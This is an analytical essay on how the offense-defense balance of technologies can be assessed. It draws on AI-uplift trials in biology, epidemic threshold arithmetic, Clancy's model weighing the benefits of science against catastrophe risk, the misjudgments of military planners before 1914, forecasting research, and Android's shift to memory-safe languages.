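If $s = o$ and $T = 20$, defenders have about 1.5 times as many capabilities as attackers when $g$ is 2 percent, and 2.2 times as many when it is 4 percent. Faster science helps defenders here because the same 20-year delay leaves attackers further behind. If AI gave small groups immediate access to half of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio at 2 percent growth would fall from 1.5 to 1.2.

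The model counts capabilities but does not weight them by how much each one achieves, and a single offensive capability could outweigh many defensive ones. It also leaves out attacks by states, which can hire large teams and may not tell them what the work is for. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said on a podcast (Wiblin, 2026) that many scientists in the Soviet weapons program believed they were working on vaccines.

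### What the record of attacks can show

Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. The contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984 caused 751 of those injuries. Leigh concludes that a lack of capability has been the main constraint, because people kept trying with whatever tools they had. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried repeatedly without large-scale success, supports this reading. But one would also expect only 33 attacks in 50 years if very few people wanted to use such weapons.

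Counts of bioterrorism incidents depend on how they are defined. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), draw on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which caused deaths. They assume about one incident a year, with at most tens of deaths.

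These counts are weak evidence about the worst cases. Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6 percent. If the true chance were 1 percent a year, about 60 percent of 50-year periods would still pass without one. The best-known attacks also provide little evidence about the argument from self-replication, because they used agents that do not readily spread from person to person, such as the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

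### Does AI remove the skill barrier?

If a lack of skill has kept attacks small, an AI model that can teach laboratory work might change the balance even if the biology stays the same. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do such work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

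Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

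The participants' accounts help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. The models also made frequent mistakes in a task that required analyzing genetic sequences, and novices would struggle to notice such errors.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real attack, because the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a whole project. But developers have since released much stronger models, and a determined attacker could take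 longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The two results are compatible if the main obstacle for novices is now physical work rather than knowledge. In that case, automated laboratories could matter more than further gains in what AI models know.

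*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk if AI had a larger effect. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a fairly complex virus, and also did well in a study of how to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not quite rule out a 10 percentage point increase in success. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 6.6 to about 17 percent, although those tasks were simpler than the ones in the forecast.

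Moulange thinks the focus on novices is misplaced because AI cannot help people who would fail anyway, and the most capable teams hardly need it, so those in the middle gain most. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as skill increases, and AI adds one unit of skill, someone with a 2 percent chance rises to about 5 percent, someone with a 50 percent chance to 73 percent, and someone with a 98 percent chance to 99 percent. Trials with novices would then understate the danger from trained biologists. Total risk also depends on how many people in each group want to attack, which no trial measures.

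### Defenses that do not need to know the pathogen

Vaccines and most drugs work against particular pathogens. Scientists can do some of the work in advance, such as developing a vaccine method they can quickly adapt, but they can't finish the product until the pathogen is identified. An attacker may also choose a pathogen that existing products do not stop.

Other defenses work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. Filters and ventilation remove pathogens from indoor air. Far-ultraviolet light inactivates microbes at wavelengths that barely penetrate human skin. Tight-fitting masks called respirators filter the air a person breathes. Broad sequencing reads the genetic material in wastewater or patient samples without looking for a particular disease, so it can reveal a new one early. Sequencing does not reduce transmission by itself, but it gives people more time to use the other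 defenses.

To shrink an outbreak, these measures must bring the average number of people each case infects below one. If each case would otherwise infect six others, transmission must fall by more than five sixths, or about 83 percent. A measure that cuts transmission by 60 percent leaves 2.4 new infections per case, so the outbreak still grows. A second measure that cuts the remainder by 60 percent brings the number to 0.96, and the outbreak slowly dies out.

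Small differences near this threshold matter a great deal. The table assumes two equally effective, independent measures and an outbreak that already has 1,000 current cases. Coverage is the share of transmission that would normally happen where both measures are in use. The second and third columns assume full coverage.

| Cut from each measure | New infections per case | Eventual total from 1,000 cases | Coverage needed to stop growth |
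|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | Keeps growing | Impossible |
| 60% | 0.96 | 25,000 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 2,200 | 92% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 1,300 | 87% |

If each measure is 60 percent effective, the measures fail when even 1 percent of transmission happens somewhere they don't reach, such as a home without filters. More effective measures can still work with larger gaps in coverage. Stopping measles, which Leigh puts at 12 to 18 infections per case, would require cutting transmission by 92 to 94 percent.

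Multiplying the effects of different defenses also assumes that they are independent. A filter and an ultraviolet lamp both clean the shared air of a room, and neither does much for two people talking face to face. A filter and a respirator work more differently, but if the people who refuse respirators also gather in the worst-ventilated rooms, the combined effect will be smaller than the multiplied figure.

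These measures can still help below the threshold by slowing the outbreak. Cutting the number of new infections per case from six to two reduces new cases in the sixth round from about 47,000 to 64. That gives people time to make a vaccine, so the two types of defense work better together.

Filters and lamps have to be installed before an attack, so people must pay to buy and run them even in ordinary years. Respirators can be stockpiled, but they protect only people who have one that fits and who wear it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the damage from its half-percentage-point rise in yearly risk at $120 billion a year. If that covers the whole world, a defense that prevented half of the damage would be worth $60 billion a year, or about $7.50 per person. That would not buy much air cleaning for most buildings, so the case for permanent equipment rests partly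 on its everyday benefits, such as fewer colds and less flu.

The threshold calculation depends most on how far a device reduces infections across a whole population, including in places without the device, and the evidence on this is the weakest. Engineers can measure how many particles the device removes from a room, but that doesn't establish its effect on the population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, says only that less indoor transmission, along with broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better laboratory safety, can probably reduce biological risk at least partly.

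Detection has a mixed record. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that the US BioWatch program, which samples city air for dangerous agents, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes. These alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. Expert ratings of preparedness are not reliable either. Clancy cites a study of an index that rated countries' readiness for epidemics shortly before Covid-19. The study found that almost none of the index's measures predicted how well countries then did.

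### What experts expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not say whether biology favors attackers overall. It finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the risk, partly because secrecy and weapons treaties limit what researchers can test and publish. It reports that one AI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Safeguards are much rarer among specialized biological AI tools, and only 3 percent of the 375 tools in one survey had any.

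At a meeting of more than 50 specialists in June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found broad agreement that AI was changing the risk, but not on how quickly. Some participants stressed that the need for hands-on skill and the unpredictability of experiments still hold attackers back. Many favored layers of defense, including safeguards in AI models, checks on synthetic DNA orders, early detection, and preparation for outbreaks that aren't prevented.

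*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how likely 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters thought it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year, and at 1.5 percent if AI reached several capabilities. The forecasts are for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If those rates held for ten years, the cumulative risk would be about 3 percent and 14 percent, respectively.

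One of the listed capabilities was matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. According to Moulange, AI had already done this in early 2025, scoring about 45 percent on a test where the best human teams scored about 40 percent. If the experts are right about what that capability implies, at least part of the increase they forecast has already happened. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because similar models helped novices much less than test scores would suggest.

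### Are the benefits of faster science worth the risk?

Biology that helps attackers also cures diseases. Clancy (2023) models this tradeoff by comparing the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause makes later generations slightly poorer and less healthy. It also delays by a year what Clancy calls the "time of perils", when small groups can make far deadlier pathogens and everyone faces an added yearly risk of death, $d$.

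In a simplified version of Clancy's model, a parent can spare a child one year of added risk, $d$, by pausing science for a year. That risk also threatens the future grandchild, so the expected loss from not pausing is $2d$ lifetimes. In return, a year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. Science is worth it if $2d$ is less than 0.386 percent, which means $d$ is below about 0.19 percent a year. Clancy's full model covers the whole population and assumes that science takes 74 years to benefit the average person. Its break-even value for $d$ is between 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year.

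Clancy takes the likely size of $d$ from a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term predictions, exchanged arguments with experts, including 14 in biosecurity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. They disagreed much more about how large the risk was. The table uses the version of Clancy's model that treats health more realistically.

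| Source of forecast | Added risk of death per year | Benefit of $1 spent on science | Added risk of extinction per year | Future value that would justify a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | $68 | 0.00016% | 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | $48 | 0.023% | 95 years |

The third column shows how much money a person earning $50,000 a year would need for the same gain in welfare, leaving extinction aside. Under both forecasts, the added deaths are well below the break-even level, so science is worthwhile. Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys everything that would have come later. The last column measures that lost future in years of the present population's welfare. Under the experts' forecast, anyone who values it at more than 95 such years should prefer the pause.

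Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four, partly because experts had overestimated biological attacks before. In an earlier study, the midpoints of experts' forecasts implied 2.75 attacks between 2013 and 2022 by the groups they considered, and there was apparently one. This is weak evidence, because even if 2.75 had been the right number to expect, there would have been one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

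The model has no parameter for the offense-defense balance, so a shift in the balance has to be represented as a change in the yearly risks. If gains for attackers multiplied the experts' forecast of the added risk of death by 3.4, it would reach the break-even level even without extinction. The superforecasters' forecast would have to rise about 63-fold to reach that level. A defense that halved the experts' extinction risk would raise the future value needed to justify a pause from 95 to about 190 years.

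Clancy also considers what happens if better science brings the dangerous period forward by a year but makes it permanently safer. Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, which means present conditions last about 50 years on average. Making each of those years 2 percent safer offsets one extra year of danger. A program that speeds up science therefore lowers extinction risk only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that an ordinary year of science cuts it by 0.26 percent, roughly an eighth of what is needed.

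Faster science would look better if it also ended the dangerous period sooner. The tournament's expert forecasts give some support for this, because they imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic falls from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. A one-time jump that makes the period start and end a year earlier would not shorten it, but a lasting increase in the speed of science would if the solution comes from research.

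## Can the balance of a future technology be known in advance?

Experts who forecast biological risk have to judge attacks that nobody has carried out and that may require tools that don't exist yet. Generals have faced a similar problem for much longer. They have to choose weapons and plans before they can see how these work in a war, and their most famous prediction was badly wrong.

### The misjudgment before 1914

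In the decades before the First World War, armies acquired faster-firing rifles, machine guns and barbed wire. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that these inventions and the railroads gave defenders a large and growing advantage, even as Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win quickly. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, and the British general R.C.B. Haking was certain that attackers would win. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, agrees that military technology should have made Europe very stable, but offensive plans instead left every state afraid of invasion.

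Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

Foch's arithmetic leaves out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover. Suppose one shot in 100 hits an exposed attacker, one in 1,000 hits an entrenched defender, and the advance takes ten minutes. The attackers lose about 5 percent of their men on the way if each soldier fires one shot a minute, and nearly half if each fires ten. Faster fire helps the defense here because the advance still takes ten minutes.

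The planners had evidence that could have corrected them. Van Evera lists four earlier wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, that had demonstrated the power of the new defenses. An impartial observer could probably have judged the battlefield balance correctly from these wars. Political reactions were harder to foresee. Studying weapons could not have shown whether Britain would stay neutral, as the German foreign secretary expected, or whether Belgium would come to terms, as the army chief hoped.

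Lieber (2007) disputes part of this account in *The New History of World War I*. Citing newer historical research, he argues that Germany's leaders neither misjudged the nature of modern war nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, they chose a war they knew would be hard, and 1914 is weaker evidence that leaders cannot foresee the balance, although Foch's calculation was still wrong.

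### Weapons and how armies use them

Even a careful study of weapons may not be enough to predict the balance. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, proposed that the balance depends mainly on armies' strategic and tactical choices, and found that this theory outperformed the usual one centered on technology. As Lynn-Jones summarizes it, attackers on a modern battlefield succeed when they mass forces at one point, disperse and hide their troops, use covering fire to slow defenders' shooting, and quickly exploit any breakthrough. They do even better against a defender with a shallow line and no mobile reserve. According to a 2005 review, Biddle's later book *Military Power* gives these methods as large a role as numbers or technology.

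If Biddle is right, two armies with the same weapons can face very different balances. Lynn-Jones doubts that anyone could measure an army's skill in these methods before it has fought at least one war. The theory may therefore be of little use for prediction, even if it explains past battles well.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, notes the conventional view that tanks favored offense in the 1930s, when few commanders outside Germany understood what they could do. Yet the conventional view of the NATO–Warsaw Pact front in the 1970s and 1980s is that defense had the advantage, although both sides relied heavily on tanks. Fearon argues that Germany had gained power over rivals who used the same technology badly, which is different from a technology making attack more effective when everyone uses it well.

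Forecasters have to either assume that both sides will use a technology as well as they can or estimate how well they will use it in practice. An AI tool that finds software flaws might favor defenders if every organization installed patches promptly, but attackers if organizations patched as slowly as they do now. Forecasts based on likely use matter more for the next few years, but they require predicting people's behavior as well as the tool's performance.

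*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined four major changes since 1850: railroads, better artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Coletta's review of Lieber's book *War and the Engineers* reports that Lieber found armies could use new mobility for defense as well as offense, and could overcome firepower with tactics such as taking cover, whereas the conventional view was that greater mobility favors offense and greater firepower favors defense. Lieber concluded that technology can occasionally favor one side, but that perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

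Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from doctrine and assumes that powerful armies soon learn to use what they have. Germany spent years between the wars reorganizing and experimenting before it defeated France in 1940. If learning takes that long, a technology can have one effect when it first appears and another after rivals catch up.

### Does the balance predict wars?

Statistical tests have given little support to the theory that an advantage for offense causes war. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, used event count models, which estimate how the number of wars and lesser military disputes changes with other conditions. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect, while other theories of international relations did help explain the number of conflicts.

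Fearon found that European wars were less common when offense was stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. From 1648 to 1789, wars were frequent and tended to last years without a decisive result. Between 1815 and 1914 they were rarer, shorter and more decisive. Fearon treats short, decisive wars between roughly equal opponents as a sign that offense has the advantage. Fearon also notes two facts that support the theory. The major powers have stayed at peace with each other since nuclear weapons appeared, and neighbors fight far more often than distant states.

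Judging the balance from actual wars avoids the need to add up the effects of every invention, such as faster transport, which helped armies advance, and breech-loading rifles, which made advancing more dangerous. But Fearon needs decades of wars to get one estimate, so the method cannot help anyone who has to decide about a technology before people use it.

Defenders of the theory also have evidence. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) studied Europe and the United States since 1789, as well as ancient China, and concluded that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon had objected that much of the support in an earlier version of this work came from counting diplomacy, such as Britain's willingness to oppose aggressors, as part of the balance. According to Lynn-Jones, Van Evera has challenged critics to find errors in the historical coding. Lynn-Jones finds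 many standard criticisms unpersuasive but agrees that the theory needs more evidence. He also suggests that technology may matter only when it gives one side an extreme advantage.

Blagden (2021) offers a different defense in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, arguing that political rivalry gives states a reason to fight, while the balance affects whether they expect to succeed with acceptable losses. A simple count of wars could easily obscure this effect. Suppose there are 20 hostile pairs of states, each with a 2 percent chance of war a year, for an average of 0.4 wars a year. If a new weapon doubles the chance to 4 percent while better relations reduce the hostile pairs to eight, the average falls to 0.32, even though the weapon has made war more likely in each remaining rivalry.

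These tests examine whether the balance makes governments choose war. Their failure matters less for catastrophic risk than it seems to, because a technology can help attackers succeed without changing that choice. The tests do give a reason to distrust anyone who predicts from a weapon's design alone how often people will use it.

### Has the balance ever changed much?

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. Tabarrok's main evidence is data on war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The death rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

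Tabarrok makes the same point about newer technologies. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must secure their own computers. On this view, anyone who predicts a radical shift from AI has the burden of proof.

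This is a fair warning against assuming that every powerful technology will upset the balance. But war deaths are a poor measure of that balance, because they depend on how often wars start, how long they last and how many people take part. Machine guns favored the defense but still increased deaths when commanders sent infantry against them. Castles, and later cannons, changed how hard it was to capture a town, whatever happened to the average death rate.

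Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Tabarrok's argument. They allow one country to destroy another's cities within hours, but no one has used them in war since 1945, so most of their danger doesn't appear in the data. Suppose that from 1945 to 2013 there was a 1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill a tenth of humanity. The expected toll would be 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. There would still be about a 50 percent chance of getting through all 68 years without such a war, and a graph of past deaths would then show none of this risk.

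Averages across states can also hide changes in what individuals can do. Rapid-fire guns and explosives let one person kill many more people than a sword did, even if they gave no army a lasting advantage over another. Tabarrok's explanation for stability is weakest for lone attackers who expect to die, since they have little to defend afterward.

### Why success rates do not reveal the balance

Better data on attacks would not solve the problem by itself. In the simple contest success function $p = A/(A+\theta D)$, quite different contests can produce the same 20 percent success rate.

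| Attack effort, $A$ | Defense effort, $D$ | Balance parameter, $\theta$ | Success rate | Success rate after two more units of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 20% | 17% |

The first contest is defense-dominant, the second is even and the third is offense-dominant. The observed success rate determines only the combination $\theta D/A$, which is 4 in each row. A government deciding whether to pay for more defense needs to know which row describes its situation, because the same two units of defense reduce risk by about 9 percentage points in the first row and 3 in the last.

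Measuring effort helps, but the shape of the formula remains uncertain. Suppose analysts know $A = 1$ and $D = 2$. In the simple formula, a 20 percent success rate means $\theta$ is 2. If outcomes instead depend on the square of relative effort, the same data mean $\theta$ is 1, and two more units of defense would cut the success rate to about 6 percent.

Analysts could distinguish these cases by watching what happens when defense changes, but defenders do not change their spending at random. A bank that expects more attacks buys more security, so the best-protected banks may also suffer the most breaches. Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding against ten of 100 targets and a 5 percent chance against the other 90. If attackers try only those ten, about half of the observed attacks succeed, although the average chance across all 100 targets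 is 9.5 percent.

Analysts don't even have a success rate for a future technology, so they have to predict $\theta$ from what the technology does or run a test to produce the missing data.

### Checklists for developers and funders

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that affect whether an AI system does more to threaten society or to protect it: the system's raw capabilities, who can use it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and legal setting.

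Corsi and colleagues apply the list to disinformation. An AI model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces even professionals, but it can also help detect subtle errors in such advice. If the developer publishes the model's weights, propagandists can retrain it to evade its safeguards, and defenders can retrain it to recognize new kinds of propaganda. If the developer offers the model only through a monitored service, staff can look for signs of misuse, such as unusually large volumes of text.

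Most of the factors can help either side, and the list has no weights for combining them, so two analysts could agree about every factor and still disagree about the balance. Corsi and colleagues say that researchers have not yet developed quantitative measures. For now, the list is more useful for finding things a developer can change, such as access and safeguards, than for predicting whether the system will favor offense.

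Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA from 2015 to 2018, developed questions that ask for more specific predictions. The agency already used a standard set, known as the Heilmeier questions, about a project's goal, novelty, cost and risks. In a 2023 interview, Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny explained that these did not cover how competitors would respond. The additional questions were:

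- How long would a major rival nation take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s take?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would its developers regret having made it?
- Which advantages of being first would last after a competitor caught up?
- How might foreign intelligence services misinterpret the program, and how could its managers reduce that risk?
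- Can researchers develop defenses before the offensive capability or alongside it?
- Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What could a red team, a group that plays the adversary, do to help answer these questions?

Matheny thinks it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that someone will steal a highly classified technology. A risk that large can make a project not worth pursuing. Suppose a project is worth 20 to its sponsor if it stays secret and −300 if a rival steals it. With a 10 percent chance of theft, its expected value is −12. The sponsor should go ahead only if the chance is below about 6 percent.

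Nobody has to label a technology offensive or defensive to answer these questions, which avoids some of the trouble that earlier disarmament conferences had. The answers to the questions about a rival nation and a terrorist group are lengths of time, so a funder can record them and later compare them with what happened. The main weakness is that the people who know a project best usually want it to continue. Matheny says research agencies often have independent laboratories check whether a technology works, but seldom ask them to act as an enemy who wants to counter it or has stolen it.

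### Testing both sides

Once a prototype exists, researchers can measure its effect on attack and defense in the same experiment. Lynn-Jones's proposed yearly army exercise would do this for existing weapons. For a software tool, an experimenter could give it to neither side, one side or both, while keeping budgets and time fixed. The results in this table are made up.

| Who has the tool | Attacks that succeed |
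|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% |
| Attackers only | 43% |
| Defenders only | 11% |
| Both sides | 27% |

Here the tool helps attackers more, because the attack success rate rises from 20 to 27 percent when both sides have it. Giving it to defenders first would still nearly halve successful attacks until attackers get their own copy. A test of attackers alone would not have shown this benefit.

Fixing effort in advance removes much of the ambiguity in observed success rates. The experimenter also needs to repeat the test with larger budgets, because growth in effort can help attackers at first and defenders later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 20 and 27 percent, the test needs more than 500 attempts in each group. Automated tests on software could provide that many, but the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had only 153 participants in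 total.

Most experiments on AI and biology have measured only one side of the balance. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* calls for randomized trials of whether AI helps expert defenders in government, universities and industry, to complement the popular trials of whether it helps students do laboratory work. It also points out that vaccine developers may not need a newly released tool or be able to fit it into their work. A trial with those developers could find such problems before a funder counts the tool as a gain for defense.

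### How far to trust forecasts

Before a prototype exists, people have to rely on judgment. Matheny cites Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political forecasts, which in many cases were not substantially better than chance. Later forecasting tournaments at IARPA showed that averaging many forecasts partly remedies this, because it cancels much of their random error. Averaging the forecasts of people with good records worked better still, but relying on the single best forecaster did not work well.

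Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. If 25 forecasters make independent errors of about 10 percentage points each, their average will typically be off by about 2 points. If they also all overestimate the attacker's chances by 10 points for the same reason, averaging will not reduce that 10-point error. European generals polled in 1913 would probably have given a confident but wrong answer about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

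Forecasts are most useful on narrow questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a public AI model will complete a certain attack within a year. Forecasters can learn from their errors on these questions, but they get no such feedback on the offense-defense balance in 2045. Discussion may not lead them to agree either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and biosecurity experts exchanged arguments, and their estimates of the added yearly risk of death from engineered pathogens still differed by a factor of about 18.

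### What people can judge early

Some features of a technology depend on how it works, so people can assess them before it is used. Others depend on what opponents do and on later inventions.

| Feature | When people can usually judge it |
|---|---|
| Whether an attack copies itself | Early, from how it works |
| Whether victims can recover | Early, from the kind of damage |
| How much a defense has to cover | Early, if the routes of attack are clear |
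| Costs of attack and defense | Roughly, from a prototype |
| Reliability against an opponent | After realistic tests or combat |
| Tactics and speed of adoption | Mostly after people start to use it |
| Later countermeasures | When someone develops them |

People can judge several features of biology early. Moulange, drawing on a study by the research organization RAND, lists four that favor attackers: pathogens replicate themselves, a vial of a pathogen costs much less than billions of vaccine doses, attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect people, and they can keep trying until someone intervenes, while defenders against a pandemic must succeed every time. But defenders have more money and can mostly work in the open.

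These features help in judging tools that seem neutral by themselves. Moulange considers AI for protein design about as useful for making disease worse as for treating it. But if the tool speeds up vaccines and pathogens equally, the pathogens still have the advantage of spreading on their own. Moulange therefore considers neutral tools insufficient in biology and prefers ones that help only defenders, such as methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Even these may also help attackers, who could use a published tracing tool to check whether a design would identify its maker.

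Autonomous weapons are much harder to judge early. According to Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields*, their net effect depends on which uses prove most important, how reliable and affordable the weapons are, and whether they make wars easier to start. Swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm air defenses, but AI can also improve those defenses. Defensive machines may be cheaper because they need less mobility and can operate on familiar ground. Russia learned how unreliable its Uran-9 combat vehicle was only after deploying it in Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its weapons while moving.

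Later inventions can make even a well-founded early forecast wrong. Most vaccines today do not spread from person to person (the live oral polio vaccine is an exception), but Moulange mentions that future ones might. If many did, pathogens would lose part of the advantage that makes biology look offense-dominant, and a forecast based on an accurate description of pathogens would still be wrong about the balance.

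## Can research choices shift the balance?

The offense-defense balance of a future technology depends partly on what researchers choose to work on, so funders can try to change it as well as predict it. For example, vaccines that spread from person to person will help defenders only if someone develops them.

Research can help defenders by increasing their total effort, raising the return on each unit of effort, or shortening the defense lag. Only a higher return changes the balance parameter, but more effort and a shorter lag can also prevent attacks.

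### Effort, return and lag

Suppose attackers discover a new method and use it against a company once a month for two years. Every attempt succeeds until the company deploys a defense. After that, success follows the simple contest success function, $p = A/(A+\theta D)$. With $A = 1$, $D = 2$ and $\theta = 2$, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success.

| Change | Success rate after deployment | Successful attacks with a 12-month lag | Successful attacks with a one-month lag |
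|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice the defensive effort | 11% | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Twice the return on effort | 11% | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Half the lag | 20% | 9.6 | 5.2 |

When the lag is long, halving it prevents about five attacks, while doubling the return prevents only one. When the lag is already short, improving the return does more.

Doubling the effort and doubling the return on that effort have the same effect here but very different costs. If 1,000 companies each spend $1 million a year on defense, doubling their effort costs another $1 billion every year. A discovery that doubles the return has to be funded only once, and all 1,000 companies can use it.

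### Preventing flaws in Android

The clearest evidence that a technical choice can improve the return on defense comes from Google's Android operating system. Many of its worst flaws have been memory-safety bugs, which are mistakes in how a program uses memory, such as writing data past the end of the space allotted for it. The programming languages C and C++ let developers make these mistakes, while Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them.

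Around 2019 the Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code but left most old code unchanged. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of all Android flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 percent in 2025. The number of these flaws has also fallen, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the lower share does not just reflect growth in other kinds of flaw.

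This worked without a complete rewrite because developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If a flaw lasts $\lambda$ years on average, about $e^{-t/\lambda}$ of the flaws remain after $t$ years. With the 2.5-year average that Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code has about one seventh as many flaws per line as new code.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, which last an average of 2.5 years before developers fix them. If developers add 400 flaws a year, fixes keep pace and the total stays at 1,000. If they find flaws twice as fast, the total falls to about 510 after five years. If they search at the original rate but add 90 percent fewer flaws, it falls to about 220. Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defense eventually wins, but their prediction fails if new code adds flaws as fast as defenders remove them. Prevention addresses this problem by reducing the number of flaws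 that new code adds.

Android is not a controlled experiment, because Google was also making its C and C++ code safer. Google says this may explain why the results were better than its simulation predicted. But the difference in flaw rates also supports the new languages. Vander Stoep reports about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines in Android's C and C++ code and one in roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. A single flaw is a small sample, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. The newer Rust code may still contain undiscovered flaws, but it would need thousands of them to match the C and C++ rate.

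The one Rust flaw also shows why it is hard to credit a single defense. Developers caught it before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system had already made it impossible to exploit.

None of these figures measures attacks. Attackers may switch to other kinds of flaw, and the estimates of how long flaws last include only known flaws. Old code can still contain serious flaws. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical memory flaw in an Android component that dates from 2017, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026).

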